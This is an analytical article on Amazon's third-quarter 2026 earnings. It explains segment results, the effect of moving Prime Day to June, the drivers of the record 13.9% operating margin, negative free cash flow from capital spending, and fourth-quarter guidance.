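# Amazon's third-quarter 2026 results: record operating margin, 39% AWS growth and negative free cash flow

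## What Amazon reported on October 29, 2026, and how to read it

Amazon.com, Inc., based in Seattle, sells goods online and in shops, carries advertising, and rents computing power to other businesses. Faster delivery helped it overtake Walmart in February as the largest American company by revenue, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). On October 29, 2026, Amazon published its accounts for the third quarter, which ended on September 30.

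Amazon (2026) reported net sales, meaning revenue after returns and discounts, of $201.9 billion, up 12% on the same quarter of 2025. It kept 13.9% of that as operating income, the highest share in its history. Sales at its cloud computing unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew 39.3%, the fastest in nearly five years. But earnings of $1.89 per share were below Wall Street analysts' forecasts. Over the twelve months to September 30, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, compared with a $14.8 billion surplus a year earlier.

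Amazon could report both a record margin and a large outflow of cash because the two figures measure different things and cover different periods. The earnings miss is relative to what people outside the company had predicted. Knowing which line of the accounts a figure comes from clears up most of the confusion about the quarter.

### The three segments

Amazon divides its accounts into three segments. Two of them, North America and International, are largely the same business in different places. Both sell goods online and in physical stores, charge outside merchants for selling on Amazon's sites, collect membership fees for the Prime delivery and video service, and sell advertising. Figures from the third quarter of 2025 show the rough proportions. Online stores took in $67.4 billion and physical stores, which include the Whole Foods Market grocery chain, $5.6 billion, according to Chain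 Store Age. TheWrap's *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3* puts subscriptions at $12.6 billion and advertising at $17.7 billion. Most of the two segments' remaining sales, about $44 billion, came from the commissions and delivery fees that outside merchants pay.

Advertising is therefore not a segment, although press reports often list it beside AWS as if it were one. Amazon includes advertising sales in its North America and International segments. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) calls the ads on Amazon's site and app a key profit driver. That is very likely right, but Amazon publishes only its advertising revenue, not the profit it makes from ads.

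AWS is the segment that rents out computing, storage and AI services to companies and public bodies. Its products include Bedrock, a service for inference, which means running an already trained AI model to answer requests. Amazon listed new agreements for the quarter with customers including Meta, OpenAI, Verizon and NATO.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's North America segment had sales of $112.9 billion and operating income of $8.7 billion. International had sales of $43.1 billion and operating income of $1.6 billion. AWS had sales of only $46.0 billion but operating income of $17.8 billion, about twice North America's. AWS accounted for 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income, so a reader who thinks of Amazon mainly as a retailer is likely to misjudge changes in its profits.

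### From sales to cash

Operating income is net sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains. In the third quarter, Amazon had net sales of $201.9 billion and about $173.8 billion of these costs, which left operating income of $28.1 billion. Its operating margin, which is operating income divided by net sales, was 13.9%.

Net income, which is operating income after interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments, was $20.7 billion. Diluted earnings per share were $1.89. This is net income divided by a share count that includes the shares employees stand to receive as pay, which works out to just under 11 billion shares.

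Amazon defines free cash flow as operating cash flow minus purchases of property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives. Operating cash flow is the cash that running the business produces before spending on buildings and machines. In the twelve months to September 30, 2026, operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so net purchases must have been about $210.7 billion.

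Profit and free cash flow differ mainly because they count equipment purchases differently. If Amazon pays $1,000 for a server and expects to use it for five years, free cash flow falls by $1,000 when it pays. Operating income falls by only $200 a year, because accountants spread the cost over the server's useful life as an expense called depreciation. A company that buys servers much faster than its old ones wear out will show healthy profits and poor cash flow for as long as the buying lasts. This accounting is proper, but it means a record margin is little guide to whether the equipment will pay for itself.

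The $42.4 billion figure covers the four quarters from October 2025 through September 2026, while the sales, margin and earnings figures cover only July to September. The Associated Press corrected an earlier version of D'Innocenzio's story that said cash flow had fallen *to* $42.4 billion, which would have meant a surplus instead of a deficit.

### Last year and the forecasts

Investors judge each quarter by two comparisons. The first is with the same quarter of the previous year, which shows whether the business grew and removes seasonal effects, which are large at Amazon. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $213.4 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, 18% more than in the previous quarter, and much of that increase came from holiday shopping. Events that move between quarters can still distort the year-over-year comparison. Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale for Prime members, fell entirely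 in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second quarter in 2026.

The other yardstick is the consensus, the average of the estimates that analysts publish before the results. It matters because a share price already reflects the profits that buyers think the company will make. The day before the results, Bishop (2026) wrote in *Amazon earnings preview* that analysts expected sales of about $202 billion, up 12%. Amazon reported $201.9 billion, up 12%. Quarterly sales had grown by almost $22 billion in a year, but an investor who had read the forecasts learned almost nothing new from the sales figure.

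Amazon earned $1.95 per share in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.89 in the third quarter of 2026, a difference of only 3%, but investors reacted in opposite ways. The 2025 figure was well above the $1.58 that analysts had expected, according to Chain Store Age, and the shares jumped more than 13%. The 2026 figure was below the $1.96 or $1.97 they had expected, and the shares fell about 7% in late trading. Earnings were not the only news on either day, so the gap between actual and expected earnings cannot explain all of either movement.

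Beating the consensus doesn't prove that the business improved, though. The 2025 profit included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's stake in the AI company Anthropic, or roughly 87 cents per share. That is more than twice the 37 cents by which Amazon beat the forecast.

There is no official consensus forecast. Data companies poll different analysts and get slightly different averages. FactSet's were earnings of $1.97 per share and sales of $202.2 billion, according to D'Innocenzio. Wheatley (2026), in *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss*, gives $1.96 and $202.31 billion and attributes them only to Wall Street. The estimates below for operating income and capital spending (cash paid for long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and warehouses) also come from Wheatley, who names no provider for them. The AWS estimate comes from Frazer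 (2026), in *Amazon Q3 earnings*, who drew on FactSet and on figures that MarketWatch and Reuters had reported. Frazer's numbers are at least consistent with each other, since sales of $45.6 billion would be 38.2% more than the $33.0 billion that Amazon (2025) reported a year earlier, which matches the growth forecast Frazer lists.

| Measure | Q3 2026 | Q3 2025 | Consensus for Q3 2026 | Where the consensus comes from |
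|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $201.9 billion | $180.2 billion | $202.2–202.3 billion | FactSet, in D'Innocenzio; unnamed provider, in Wheatley |
| Operating income | $28.1 billion | $17.4 billion | $26.2 billion | Unnamed provider, in Wheatley |
| Net income | $20.7 billion | $21.2 billion | – | – |
| Earnings per share | $1.89 | $1.95 | $1.96–1.97 | Unnamed provider, in Wheatley; FactSet, in D'Innocenzio |
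| AWS sales | $45.98 billion | $33.0 billion | $45.6 billion | FactSet, MarketWatch and Reuters, in Frazer |
| Advertising sales | $19.64 billion | $17.7 billion | Higher than the result | Herrera; Frazer |
| Capital spending | $77.3 billion | $35.1 billion | $58.7 billion | Unnamed provider, in Wheatley |

The sales miss hardly deserved the headlines it got. Amazon fell short of expectations by between $260 million and $370 million, which is less than 0.2% of sales, or about three to four hours' worth at the quarter's average of $2.2 billion a day.

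The miss on earnings is odder, because operating income beat its forecast by $1.9 billion, or 7%. Analysts' forecast of $1.96 per share implied net income of about $21.5 billion, roughly $4.7 billion less than the $26.2 billion they expected in operating income. The actual difference, which consists of tax, interest and investment results, was $7.4 billion. So the shortfall came from those items rather than from the shops and data centers. The calculation is rough, since the two average forecasts may not come from the same analysts, but that alone probably doesn't explain a discrepancy of nearly $3 billion.

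Amazon's $1.89 is net income per diluted share, with stock compensation counted as a cost. Wheatley also mistakenly describes it as earnings before certain costs such as stock compensation. Many technology companies publish an adjusted figure of that kind.

AWS beat its forecast by only about 1%, although Amazon led its announcement with that result. Advertising growth was disappointing, at 11% compared with 24% a year earlier. *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the 11% figure. Herrera gives 12%, but an increase from $17.7 billion to $19.64 billion is 11%. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026) links the slowdown to the change in Prime Day's date and reports that advertisers spent $172 million less than in the second quarter.

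Capital spending was by far the largest surprise. Amazon spent $18.6 billion, or 32%, more than analysts had expected, and more than twice what it had spent in the same quarter of 2025. It left its forecast for the whole of 2026 at about $220 billion. Wheatley thinks that repeating the annual figure obscured how much Amazon had just spent, which is a fair point about the headlines. But if the annual total holds, the extra third-quarter spending only came earlier than expected, and it leaves less to spend in the fourth quarter.

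### What Amazon expects for the fourth quarter

Amazon also gave guidance, its forecast for the next quarter. It expects net sales of $240 billion to $247 billion, up 12% to 16% from a year earlier, and operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, up from $25.0 billion.

Part of the disappointment on October 29 concerned Amazon's fourth-quarter guidance. D'Innocenzio reports that FactSet's consensus for sales was $244.16 billion, which is within Amazon's range and only about 0.3% above its midpoint of $243.5 billion. The guidance for operating income was weaker, with Herrera reporting that Amazon's range was lower than analysts had predicted.

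That range looks weak compared with the third quarter but stronger compared with a year earlier. It implies year-on-year growth in operating income of 14% to 34%, well below the third quarter's 61%. At the midpoints of the sales and operating income ranges, Amazon's operating margin would be 12.7%, below the third quarter's record 13.9% but a percentage point above the 11.7% of the fourth quarter of 2025. Holiday shopping may explain some of the drop from the third quarter, since it raises the share of sales that comes from retail, where Amazon earns far less per dollar than at AWS.

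## Net sales growth and the move of Prime Day

Amazon's sales growth slowed from 20% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, mainly because Prime Day moved from July to June. Amazon reported that sales grew 13% excluding changes in exchange rates. It also reported that the Prime Day move lowered third-quarter growth by about four percentage points, so growth would otherwise have been roughly 16%. Applying both adjustments gives growth of between 16% and 17%.

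### Exchange rates

Amazon sells in many currencies but reports in dollars, so when the dollar strengthens, the same sales in Germany convert to fewer dollars. The correction values this year's foreign sales at last year's exchange rates. In the third quarter, it added $0.9 billion to sales and raised growth from 12.1% to 12.6%. Rounding these rates to 12% and 13% makes the effect look twice as large.

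Nearly all of the $0.9 billion belongs to the International segment, whose sales rose 5% in dollars and 8% without currency changes.

Currency matters more when comparing the third quarter with the first. Amazon (2026) reported first-quarter growth of 17%, but a weaker dollar had added $2.9 billion to sales, and without it growth was 15%. So currency accounts for about half of the fall in growth from 17% to 12%.

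### Why the sale moved

In 2025 Prime Day ran from July 8 to 11, according to PPC Land's *amazon prime day is back in june 2026* (2026). In 2026 Amazon held it from June 23 to 26 in the United States and most other large countries, days before the second quarter closed.

In Reuters' *Amazon moves Prime Day back to June, keeps it a four-day event* (2026), Jamil Ghani, a vice president at Prime, cited the football World Cup and the 250th anniversary of American independence, and said the company had thought the week of June 22 was the best one. The World Cup doesn't explain much, because it ran from June 11 to July 19 and would have overlapped with Prime Day on either set of dates. Journalists disagree about the motive. Fortune's *Amazon Prime Day isn't a midsummer shopping event anymore* (2026) describes Amazon as hurrying to reach shoppers before the tournament, summer travel and rival retailers'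 sales. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Moved Its Prime Day to June This Year* suggests Amazon wanted to reach people who were already in a party mood. PPC Land reports that analysts and brand managers had been discussing another theory since February, that Amazon wanted the revenue in the second quarter. The move shifted sales from the third quarter to the second.

On July 30, Amazon (2026) forecast third-quarter sales of $197 billion to $202 billion and warned that the Prime Day shift would take nearly 400 basis points off growth. Analysts who then predicted $202.2 billion or more slightly exceeded the top of that range. Prime Day therefore explains the low growth rate but does little to explain the small miss against the consensus, since analysts already knew about the shift.

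### How much revenue moved

Applying Amazon's 4 percentage points to the $180.2 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2025 gives about $7.2 billion, a rough estimate of the additional sales Amazon would have made in July 2026 if it had kept Prime Day's old dates.

In its July guidance, Amazon described a slightly different calculation that removes Prime Day from both years instead of adding it back to 2026. If Amazon used the same method in October, and few countries held the sale in the third quarter of 2026, the 2025 event brought in about $6.2 billion. The two estimates are compatible, because 16% growth over a year would raise $6.2 billion to $7.2 billion.

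Both figures are far below the $24.1 billion of American online spending that Reuters, citing Adobe Analytics, links to the 2025 event. Adobe's number covers online spending in general, not just at Amazon. And when an outside merchant sells something on Amazon's site, Amazon counts only its fees as revenue, not the price of the goods.

Growth can also be measured without Amazon's estimate by adding the second and third quarters. Together they include one full Prime Day in each year, so the move doesn't affect the comparison. Amazon's sales over those six months rose 15.7%, from $347.9 billion in 2025 to $402.5 billion in 2026.

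Amazon has an interest in overstating the effect of Prime Day's move, but its figure of 4 percentage points seems about right. Moving $7.2 billion in sales from the second quarter to the third gives growth of 15% in the second quarter and 16% in the third, which looks normal. An 8-point effect would give 11% and then 20%, a jump with no good explanation. Amazon's total growth therefore did not slow over the summer.

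### The stores without AWS

The total includes AWS, which is unrelated to Prime Day and supplied $13.0 billion of the $21.8 billion increase in quarterly sales. The other two segments together grew only 6%. The table gives year-over-year growth for each segment and for two of the larger lines of business within them. The first column excludes currency changes because they were unusually large in that quarter. The other columns use sales in dollars as reported.

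| | Q1 2026, without currency changes | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q2 and Q3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Amazon | 15% | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| North America | 12% | 16% | 6% | 11% |
| International | 11% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Online stores | 9% | 15% | 2% | 8% |
| Advertising | 22% | 26% | 11% | 18% |

North America's sales over the two quarters were $229.1 billion, up 11% from $206.3 billion a year earlier. That is in line with the three quarters before the shift, when the segment grew between 10% and 12%. If the segment's underlying growth was a steady 11% in both quarters, about $5 billion of its sales must have moved from July to June. The same calculation for International, after removing currency effects, gives about $1.3 billion. The total is a little over $6 billion, close to the figures derived from Amazon's correction.

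鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, wrongly says that North America and International sales still grew 6% and 8% excluding the Prime Day shift. The 6% is North America's reported growth, from $106.3 billion to $112.9 billion, and the 8% for International is adjusted only for currency. A reader who took these figures as adjusted for Prime Day would conclude that Amazon's American retail business had slowed to about half its earlier pace.

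Sales from online stores, which cover goods that Amazon itself sells on its sites, grew 2%, the slowest rate since early 2023 according to 鲍. Over the two quarters combined, they grew about 8%, the same as in the second half of 2025. For online stores, the evidence does not support Herrera's claim that the performance of Amazon's non-cloud businesses is weakening.

### Advertising

Herrera's argument is stronger for advertising. Advertising revenue grew 11%, or 12% excluding currency changes, according to Rijo, which probably explains Herrera's higher figure. In each of the four quarters to March 2026, it had grown 22% excluding currency changes.

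Amazon attributes the slower advertising growth to timing, mainly Prime Day and "a couple other timing factors". 鲍 reports that executives on the earnings call put the effect at about 8.5 percentage points, which would be $1.5 billion of advertising revenue. Adding those points back gives growth of 20% or 21%, nearly the earlier rate.

However, if that revenue had simply moved into June, advertising should have grown faster in the second quarter than it did. It grew 26%, only 4 points above its usual pace, and those 4 points were worth about $0.6 billion. Either the unnamed timing factors moved revenue to or from some other quarter, or advertising growth without Prime Day had already slowed to around 17% in the spring. Advertising grew 18% over the two quarters together, and Rijo reports that Amazon expects growth "in the high teens" for the fourth quarter, when neither year has a Prime Day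 to distort the comparison. Advertising growth seems to have slowed by a few points, but most of the drop from 26% to 11% is due to timing.

### Groceries, delivery speed and unit costs

On the call, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argued that some people underestimate the retail business. According to 东方财富网's *亚马逊财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, he said the number of items sold rose almost 15% in the year to date. Amazon had reported growth of 15% for the first quarter and 17% for the second, so third-quarter growth was probably around 12%.

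Amazon sold perhaps 12% more items in the third quarter, while its online store sales rose 2%. This is partly because the item count includes outside merchants' goods, which make up about 60% of the total and whose fees Amazon reports on a separate line. But that does not fully explain why the gap was about 10 points, compared with 2 points in the second quarter and 6 in the first. Shoppers probably buy more expensive items during Prime Day, so a quarter without it loses a larger percentage of sales revenue than of items sold.

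Groceries also widen the gap because they are cheap. Jassy told analysts that groceries and everyday essentials made up about half of the items sold and grew three times as fast as other categories in the third quarter. Their sales over twelve months were almost $250 billion, counting the full price of merchants' goods. The comparison with other categories is hard to interpret without the growth rates themselves. If Prime Day mainly lifts sales of electronics and clothing, its absence would slow growth in those categories and make groceries look better by comparison.

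Amazon argues that groceries bring people back to buy other things. Customers who use same-day delivery for fresh food buy seven times as many everyday essentials as other customers, according to the translation in 东方财富网. It is unclear how much of that difference the service causes, because people who already buy most of their household goods from Amazon are also the most likely to try its fresh food.

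Faster delivery makes the grocery business practical. In the third quarter, Amazon delivered more than 1.5 billion items to Prime members the same or next day, which Jassy called a record. Amazon Now, which promises delivery within about half an hour, reached more than 450 cities and towns, up from just over 250 in July.

Jassy also expects the cost of fulfilling each item to fall for a fourth straight year, and Amazon reportedly doubled its fleet of robotic arms in 2026. The second-quarter accounts only partly support his expectation. Amazon sold 17% more items and spent 14% more on fulfillment, which is mostly the cost of running warehouses, so that cost fell by 2% or 3% per item. But shipping costs rose 19%, so shipping each item cost slightly more. Executives warned that fuel and long-distance freight would cost more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and that surcharges on merchants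 would cover only some of the increase.

### What the fourth-quarter forecast implies

Besides the timing of Prime Day, the main possible explanation for slow retail sales is weak consumer demand. Entrepreneur notes that American consumer sentiment hit a record low in May and that Amazon filled Prime Day with cheap groceries and soap. If shoppers were cutting back, sales should remain weak in the fourth quarter. If the timing fully explains the slow sales, North America and International should together grow about 11% that quarter, as they did over the second and third quarters combined.

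Amazon's sales guidance of $240 billion to $247 billion is for the whole company, so estimating growth outside AWS requires an assumption about AWS. If AWS grows 39% again, its sales will be about $49.6 billion. That leaves $190 billion to $197 billion for the other two segments, which would be growth of 7% to 11%, with a midpoint of 9%. Faster growth at AWS would leave less for the other segments, and exchange rates could shift the result by about a percentage point in either direction.

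The guidance's midpoint is below analysts' forecasts, which 鲍 takes as a sign that online sales will not recover quickly. The gap is too small to show much, however. Growth of 9% would be a clear improvement on the third quarter's 6%, though still about 2 points short of a full recovery.

Those 2 points of slowdown may only reflect a cautious forecast. Amazon (2025) forecast sales of $206 billion to $213 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, and actual sales were $213.4 billion. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were within $0.1 billion of the top of the forecast range, helped slightly by exchange rates. Two quarters are limited evidence, but if sales are near the top of the range again, retail growth will be about 11% and there will be no slowdown left to explain. A result near the midpoint would suggest some weakness in the stores that Prime Day does not explain.

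## The record operating margin of 13.9%

Amazon's operating margin was 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% a year earlier. More than half of the 4.2-point rise came from the absence of special charges that had reduced profit in 2025. Most of the rest came from the growth of AWS, whose operating margin is about five times that of the North America segment. The retail business's margin was probably about the same as a year earlier.

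The table gives operating margins since the start of 2025. Amazon published the margins for the first six quarters. The segment margins for the third quarter of 2026 come from rounded sales and income, so International's could be anywhere from 3.6% to 3.8%. The other two segment margins are accurate to within about 0.05 percentage points.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
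|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 6.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| International | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| AWS | 39.5% | 32.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% | 37.7% | 39.4% | 38.6% |
| All of Amazon | 11.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AWS's share of sales | 18.8% | 18.4% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 22.8% |

None of the three segments had its highest margin in the third quarter. North America's was higher in the fourth quarter of 2025, International's in the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and AWS's in the first quarter of 2025. The company's record was also narrow, since about half a billion dollars of extra costs, on sales of $202 billion, would have left its margin below the second quarter's.

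### The special charges of 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded two special charges: $2.5 billion for a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and $1.8 billion for estimated severance pay, mainly for jobs it planned to cut. Without them, operating income would have been $21.7 billion instead of $17.4 billion, and the margin just over 12%. Amazon named no special charges for the third quarter of 2026, so their absence accounts for about 2.4 points of the 4.2-point rise in margin.

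The charges also make profit growth look larger than it was. Operating income rose 61% from the reported figure for 2025 but only 29% from the figure without charges, which is still more than twice the growth rate of sales.

Whether to exclude severance is debatable. A legal settlement of this size is unusual, but Amazon recorded another $730 million of severance in the following quarter, and a company that repeatedly cuts jobs could reasonably count severance as a normal cost. Excluding only the settlement gives a 2025 margin of 11.1%, and the settlement's absence in 2026 explains 1.4 points of the rise. Severance also distorts the comparison because Amazon bore the cost of the cuts in 2025 and benefited from a smaller payroll in 2026.

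### The mix effect

About 1.8 points of the rise remain after removing both charges. Amazon's total margin is an average of the segments' margins, weighted by each segment's share of sales. It can therefore rise because the segments become more profitable or because the most profitable one becomes a larger part of the company. The change due to the shares is the mix effect. The following formula separates the two:

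**Change in total margin = sum of (change in share × average margin) + sum of (change in margin × average share)**

Each sum runs over the three segments, and each average is the midpoint of the two quarters' values. The first sum is the mix effect, and the second is the change within segments. AWS's share of sales rose by 4.45 points and its average margin was 37.1%, so it added 0.0445 × 37.1, or 1.65 points, to the mix effect. North America and International lost share, which reduced the mix effect by about 0.3 points.

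The calculation needs 2025 segment margins without the special charges. Amazon assigned the whole settlement to North America. It said all three segments bore some of the severance but did not give the split, so the table divides the severance among them in proportion to sales.

| | Share of sales, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | Margin without charges | Mix effect, in points | Change within the segment, in points |
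|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.0% to 55.9% | 7.9% to 7.7% | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| International | 22.7% to 21.3% | 3.9% to 3.7% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| AWS | 18.3% to 22.8% | 35.6% to 38.6% | +1.65 | +0.62 |
| All of Amazon | | 12.1% to 13.9% | +1.36 | +0.48 |

The mix effect is therefore about 1.4 points, or roughly three-quarters of what the charges don't explain. The assumption about severance hardly affects this result. The mix effect would be 1.5 points if all $1.8 billion had fallen on AWS and 1.3 points if it had all fallen on North America.

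The changes within segments are much more sensitive to how the severance is split. In the table, AWS accounts for all of the improvement, and its costs grew 31% while its sales grew 39%. But if AWS had borne more than about $1.3 billion of the severance, its margin excluding charges would have fallen over the year. If the split were tilted further toward North America instead, AWS's improvement would be larger and North America's small decline would be clearer.

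### How the total rose while every segment's margin fell

The second quarter of 2026 is a cleaner comparison because Amazon named no special charges in it. From the second quarter to the third, all three segments' margins fell, but the overall margin rose from 13.7% to 13.9%. Rounding can't explain the declines, because even with the most favorable unrounded figures, North America's margin fell from 7.85% to below 7.8%, and the other two segments' margins fell by more.

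| | Share of sales, Q2 to Q3 2026 | Margin | Mix effect, in points | Change within the segment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 57.9% to 55.9% | 7.9% to 7.7% | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| International | 21.0% to 21.3% | 4.1% to 3.7% | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| AWS | 21.1% to 22.8% | 39.4% to 38.6% | +0.67 | −0.16 |
| All of Amazon | | 13.7% to 13.9% | +0.52 | −0.31 |

Lower margins within the segments reduced Amazon's operating margin by 0.3 percentage points, but AWS's larger share of sales added 0.5. If the segments had kept their second-quarter shares of sales, the margin would have dropped to 13.4%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a total moves in the opposite direction from all of its parts.

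The decline in AWS's margin is small, but it goes against the usual seasonal pattern. Amazon's stock-based compensation expense peaks in the second quarter. It fell by $1.4 billion from the second to the third quarter of 2024, and by $1.7 billion a year later. AWS's margin rose both times, from 35.5% to 38.1% in 2024 and from 32.9% to 34.6% in 2025, even though severance costs lowered the third-quarter margin in 2025. In 2026 the margin fell from 39.4% to 38.6%.

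Jassy told analysts that memory and other components had become more expensive and that capital spending was adding heavily to depreciation, according to 鲍's published translation of the call. Either could explain the decline at AWS, though one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

### What the missing Prime Day sales did to the margin

Part of AWS's gain in share came from Amazon holding Prime Day in June, which moved about $7.2 billion of retail sales out of the third quarter. At the 6.6% combined margin of North America and International, those sales would have added about $0.5 billion of operating income. Including them, Amazon would have had operating income of $28.6 billion on sales of $209.1 billion, a margin of 13.7% instead of 13.9%.

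The move therefore raised the third-quarter margin by about a quarter of a point. That quarter-point is part of the 1.4-point mix effect in the comparison with 2025, and the other 1.1 points or so come from AWS growing faster than the rest of the company.

A change of 0.25 percentage points is enough to change which quarter holds the record. Moving the same $7.2 billion out of the second quarter would raise that quarter's margin from 13.7% to about 13.9%. If Amazon had kept Prime Day in July, its margin would probably have peaked in the second quarter and then fallen.

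The third quarter would have kept its record on the old calendar only if Prime Day sales had an operating margin above about 11%. Amazon does not publish that margin. Discounts reduce the profit on each item, but the event attracts advertising, and a warehouse's rent does not rise with the number of parcels it ships, so additional sales can have a higher margin than average ones.

North America's results suggest a lower figure. The segment's margin was 7.9% in both the first quarter of 2026, which had no Prime Day, and the second, which had one. If Prime Day were far more or less profitable than ordinary sales, the two margins would probably differ, unless something else offset the effect.

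### Whether the stores became more profitable

In the results announcement, Jassy said that Amazon was gaining retail market share "with improving margins". The third-quarter figures are not enough to show whether margins improved. North America's margin excluding the settlement rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, but the segment's part of the severance charge lowered the 6.9%. If that part was more than about $0.9 billion, or half the total severance, the margin excluding both charges fell.

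The first two quarters of 2026 support Jassy's claim better. North America's margin was 1.6 points higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, but only 0.3 points higher in the second.

On the call, Jassy went further, saying he knew of no other retailer with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue that was growing as fast with a double-digit operating margin, including advertising. The segment accounts do not show a double-digit margin. North America and International together had $10.3 billion of operating income in the third quarter and would have needed $15.6 billion to reach 10%. Jassy may have excluded the costs of younger ventures, such as Amazon's satellite network and its robotaxi company Zoox. These ventures are not part of AWS, so their costs must fall in the other two segments. Without figures for them, nobody outside the company can check the claim.

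#### Advertising

Advertising is the most likely source of higher retail margins because selling space on an existing page costs little. Advertising sales rose by $1.9 billion over the year, and their share of the two retail segments' sales rose from 12.0% to 12.6%. If Amazon keeps 40 to 50 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, which is an assumption, the larger share would add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to the retail margin.

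The retail segments' operating income, excluding special charges, rose by between zero and $1.8 billion, depending on their share of the severance costs. Even the higher figure is less than the increase in advertising revenue. So if most of the new advertising revenue was profit, the rest of the retail business may have earned no more than in 2025, despite higher sales. If Amazon keeps more than 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, its advertising profit exceeds the two segments' combined operating income, and the rest of their business as a whole loses money.

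#### Warehouse and delivery costs

Margins could stay flat even if Jassy is right that the cost of fulfilling each item will fall for a fourth straight year. In the second quarter of 2026, lower fulfillment costs per item saved Amazon about $0.8 billion compared with a year earlier, or 0.4 percentage points of margin, but higher shipping costs per item added $0.5 billion. The net saving was about $0.2 billion, or 0.1 percentage points.

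Even that saving did not help the retail margin, because revenue per item fell faster than cost per item. Fulfillment and shipping costs rose from 36.1% of the retail segments' sales in the second quarter of 2025 to 36.3% a year later. Groceries and other cheap everyday goods have this effect. If a box of cereal replaces a pair of headphones, a warehouse can handle the cereal for less than it did last year and still spend more per dollar of sales.

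#### Robots

Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had more than a million robots in its warehouses. They may have helped reduce fulfillment costs. Amazon's workforce grew 3%, to 1,595,000, in the year to June 2026, while the company sold 17% more items in the second quarter than a year earlier. But the headcount excludes contractors and temporary staff, so some of the gap could come from work that Amazon outsourced.

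Amazon has not published how much its robots save. The second quarter's $0.8 billion fulfillment saving is a rough ceiling on their contribution for that quarter, if other influences on warehouse costs cancelled out. The saving also reflects better layouts, shorter distances and changes in what people buy.

The number of robots is weak evidence, since some fail to become useful. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, which coordinates several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon noted on the article that it was no longer using Blue Jay in its operations but would continue to use the underlying technology.

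#### Job cuts

There is some evidence that job cuts saved Amazon money, even though its total headcount rose. Most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery, so headcount can rise even when Amazon cuts thousands of office jobs. Savings on office staff should appear mainly in expenses such as sales and marketing and general administration. Those two expenses together rose by less than 1% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while sales rose 20%. Their share of sales fell from 8.6% to 7.2%, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 2.3-point rise in Amazon's total operating margin over that period.

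Some of that would have happened without job cuts, since a growing company does not need proportionally more lawyers and accountants. Amazon may also have bought less advertising for itself. Stock pay fell 8% from a year earlier, and the number of shares that Amazon had promised to employees fell 16%. Both declines could reflect fewer highly paid staff, but they could also reflect more pay in cash or a higher share price, which reduces the number of shares needed for a grant of a given value.

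Amazon set aside $2.5 billion for severance in the second half of 2025. If the average departing employee received half a year's pay, the job cuts would save roughly $5 billion a year, or $1.3 billion a quarter. That would be 0.6 percentage points of the third-quarter margin, slightly more than the entire margin improvement within segments. The savings would be smaller if the payouts were more generous, and Amazon may have refilled some of the positions or spent the money elsewhere. Still, job cuts explain the lower costs more convincingly than robots do, because the expenses that shrank relative to sales are the ones that include office staff's pay.

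### The margin that Amazon's guidance implies

Amazon's fourth-quarter guidance implies an operating margin of 12.7% at the midpoint. The margin would be 11.9% if sales and operating income were both at the low ends of their ranges and 13.6% if both were at the high ends, still below the third quarter's 13.9%.

Holiday shopping explains most of the expected 1.2-point drop in operating margin, because it reduces AWS's share of sales. If AWS grows 39% again, its share will fall from 22.8% to about 20.4%, which would take about 0.8 points off the total margin.

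Amazon's reported operating margin in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 11.7%, after $2.4 billion of special charges: $1.1 billion for Italian tax disputes and a lawsuit, $730 million for severance, and $610 million mainly for stores that had lost value. Without these charges, operating income was $27.4 billion and the margin was 12.8%. The midpoint of the new guidance would therefore mean no improvement on that adjusted margin, even though AWS will make up a much larger share of sales than the 16.7% of a year earlier.

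For that to happen, margins within the segments would have to fall. If AWS keeps its 38.6% margin, the midpoint implies a retail margin of about 6.1%, compared with 7.0% in the fourth quarter of 2025, even though the special charges reduced that figure. If retail matches its 7.0% instead, AWS's margin would drop to about 35%. Amazon's warning about fuel and freight prices suggests that the decline would be in retail. The difference between retail margins of 7.0% and 6.1% is about $1.8 billion, roughly 6% of what Amazon spent on shipping in the fourth quarter of 2025.

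The guidance may be cautious. In July, Amazon forecast third-quarter operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion, a range whose midpoint implied a margin of 12.3%. Actual income was $1.6 billion above the top of the range. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon had forecast $21 billion to $26 billion, assuming no further restructurings or legal settlements. Income excluding special charges was $1.4 billion above the top of that range.

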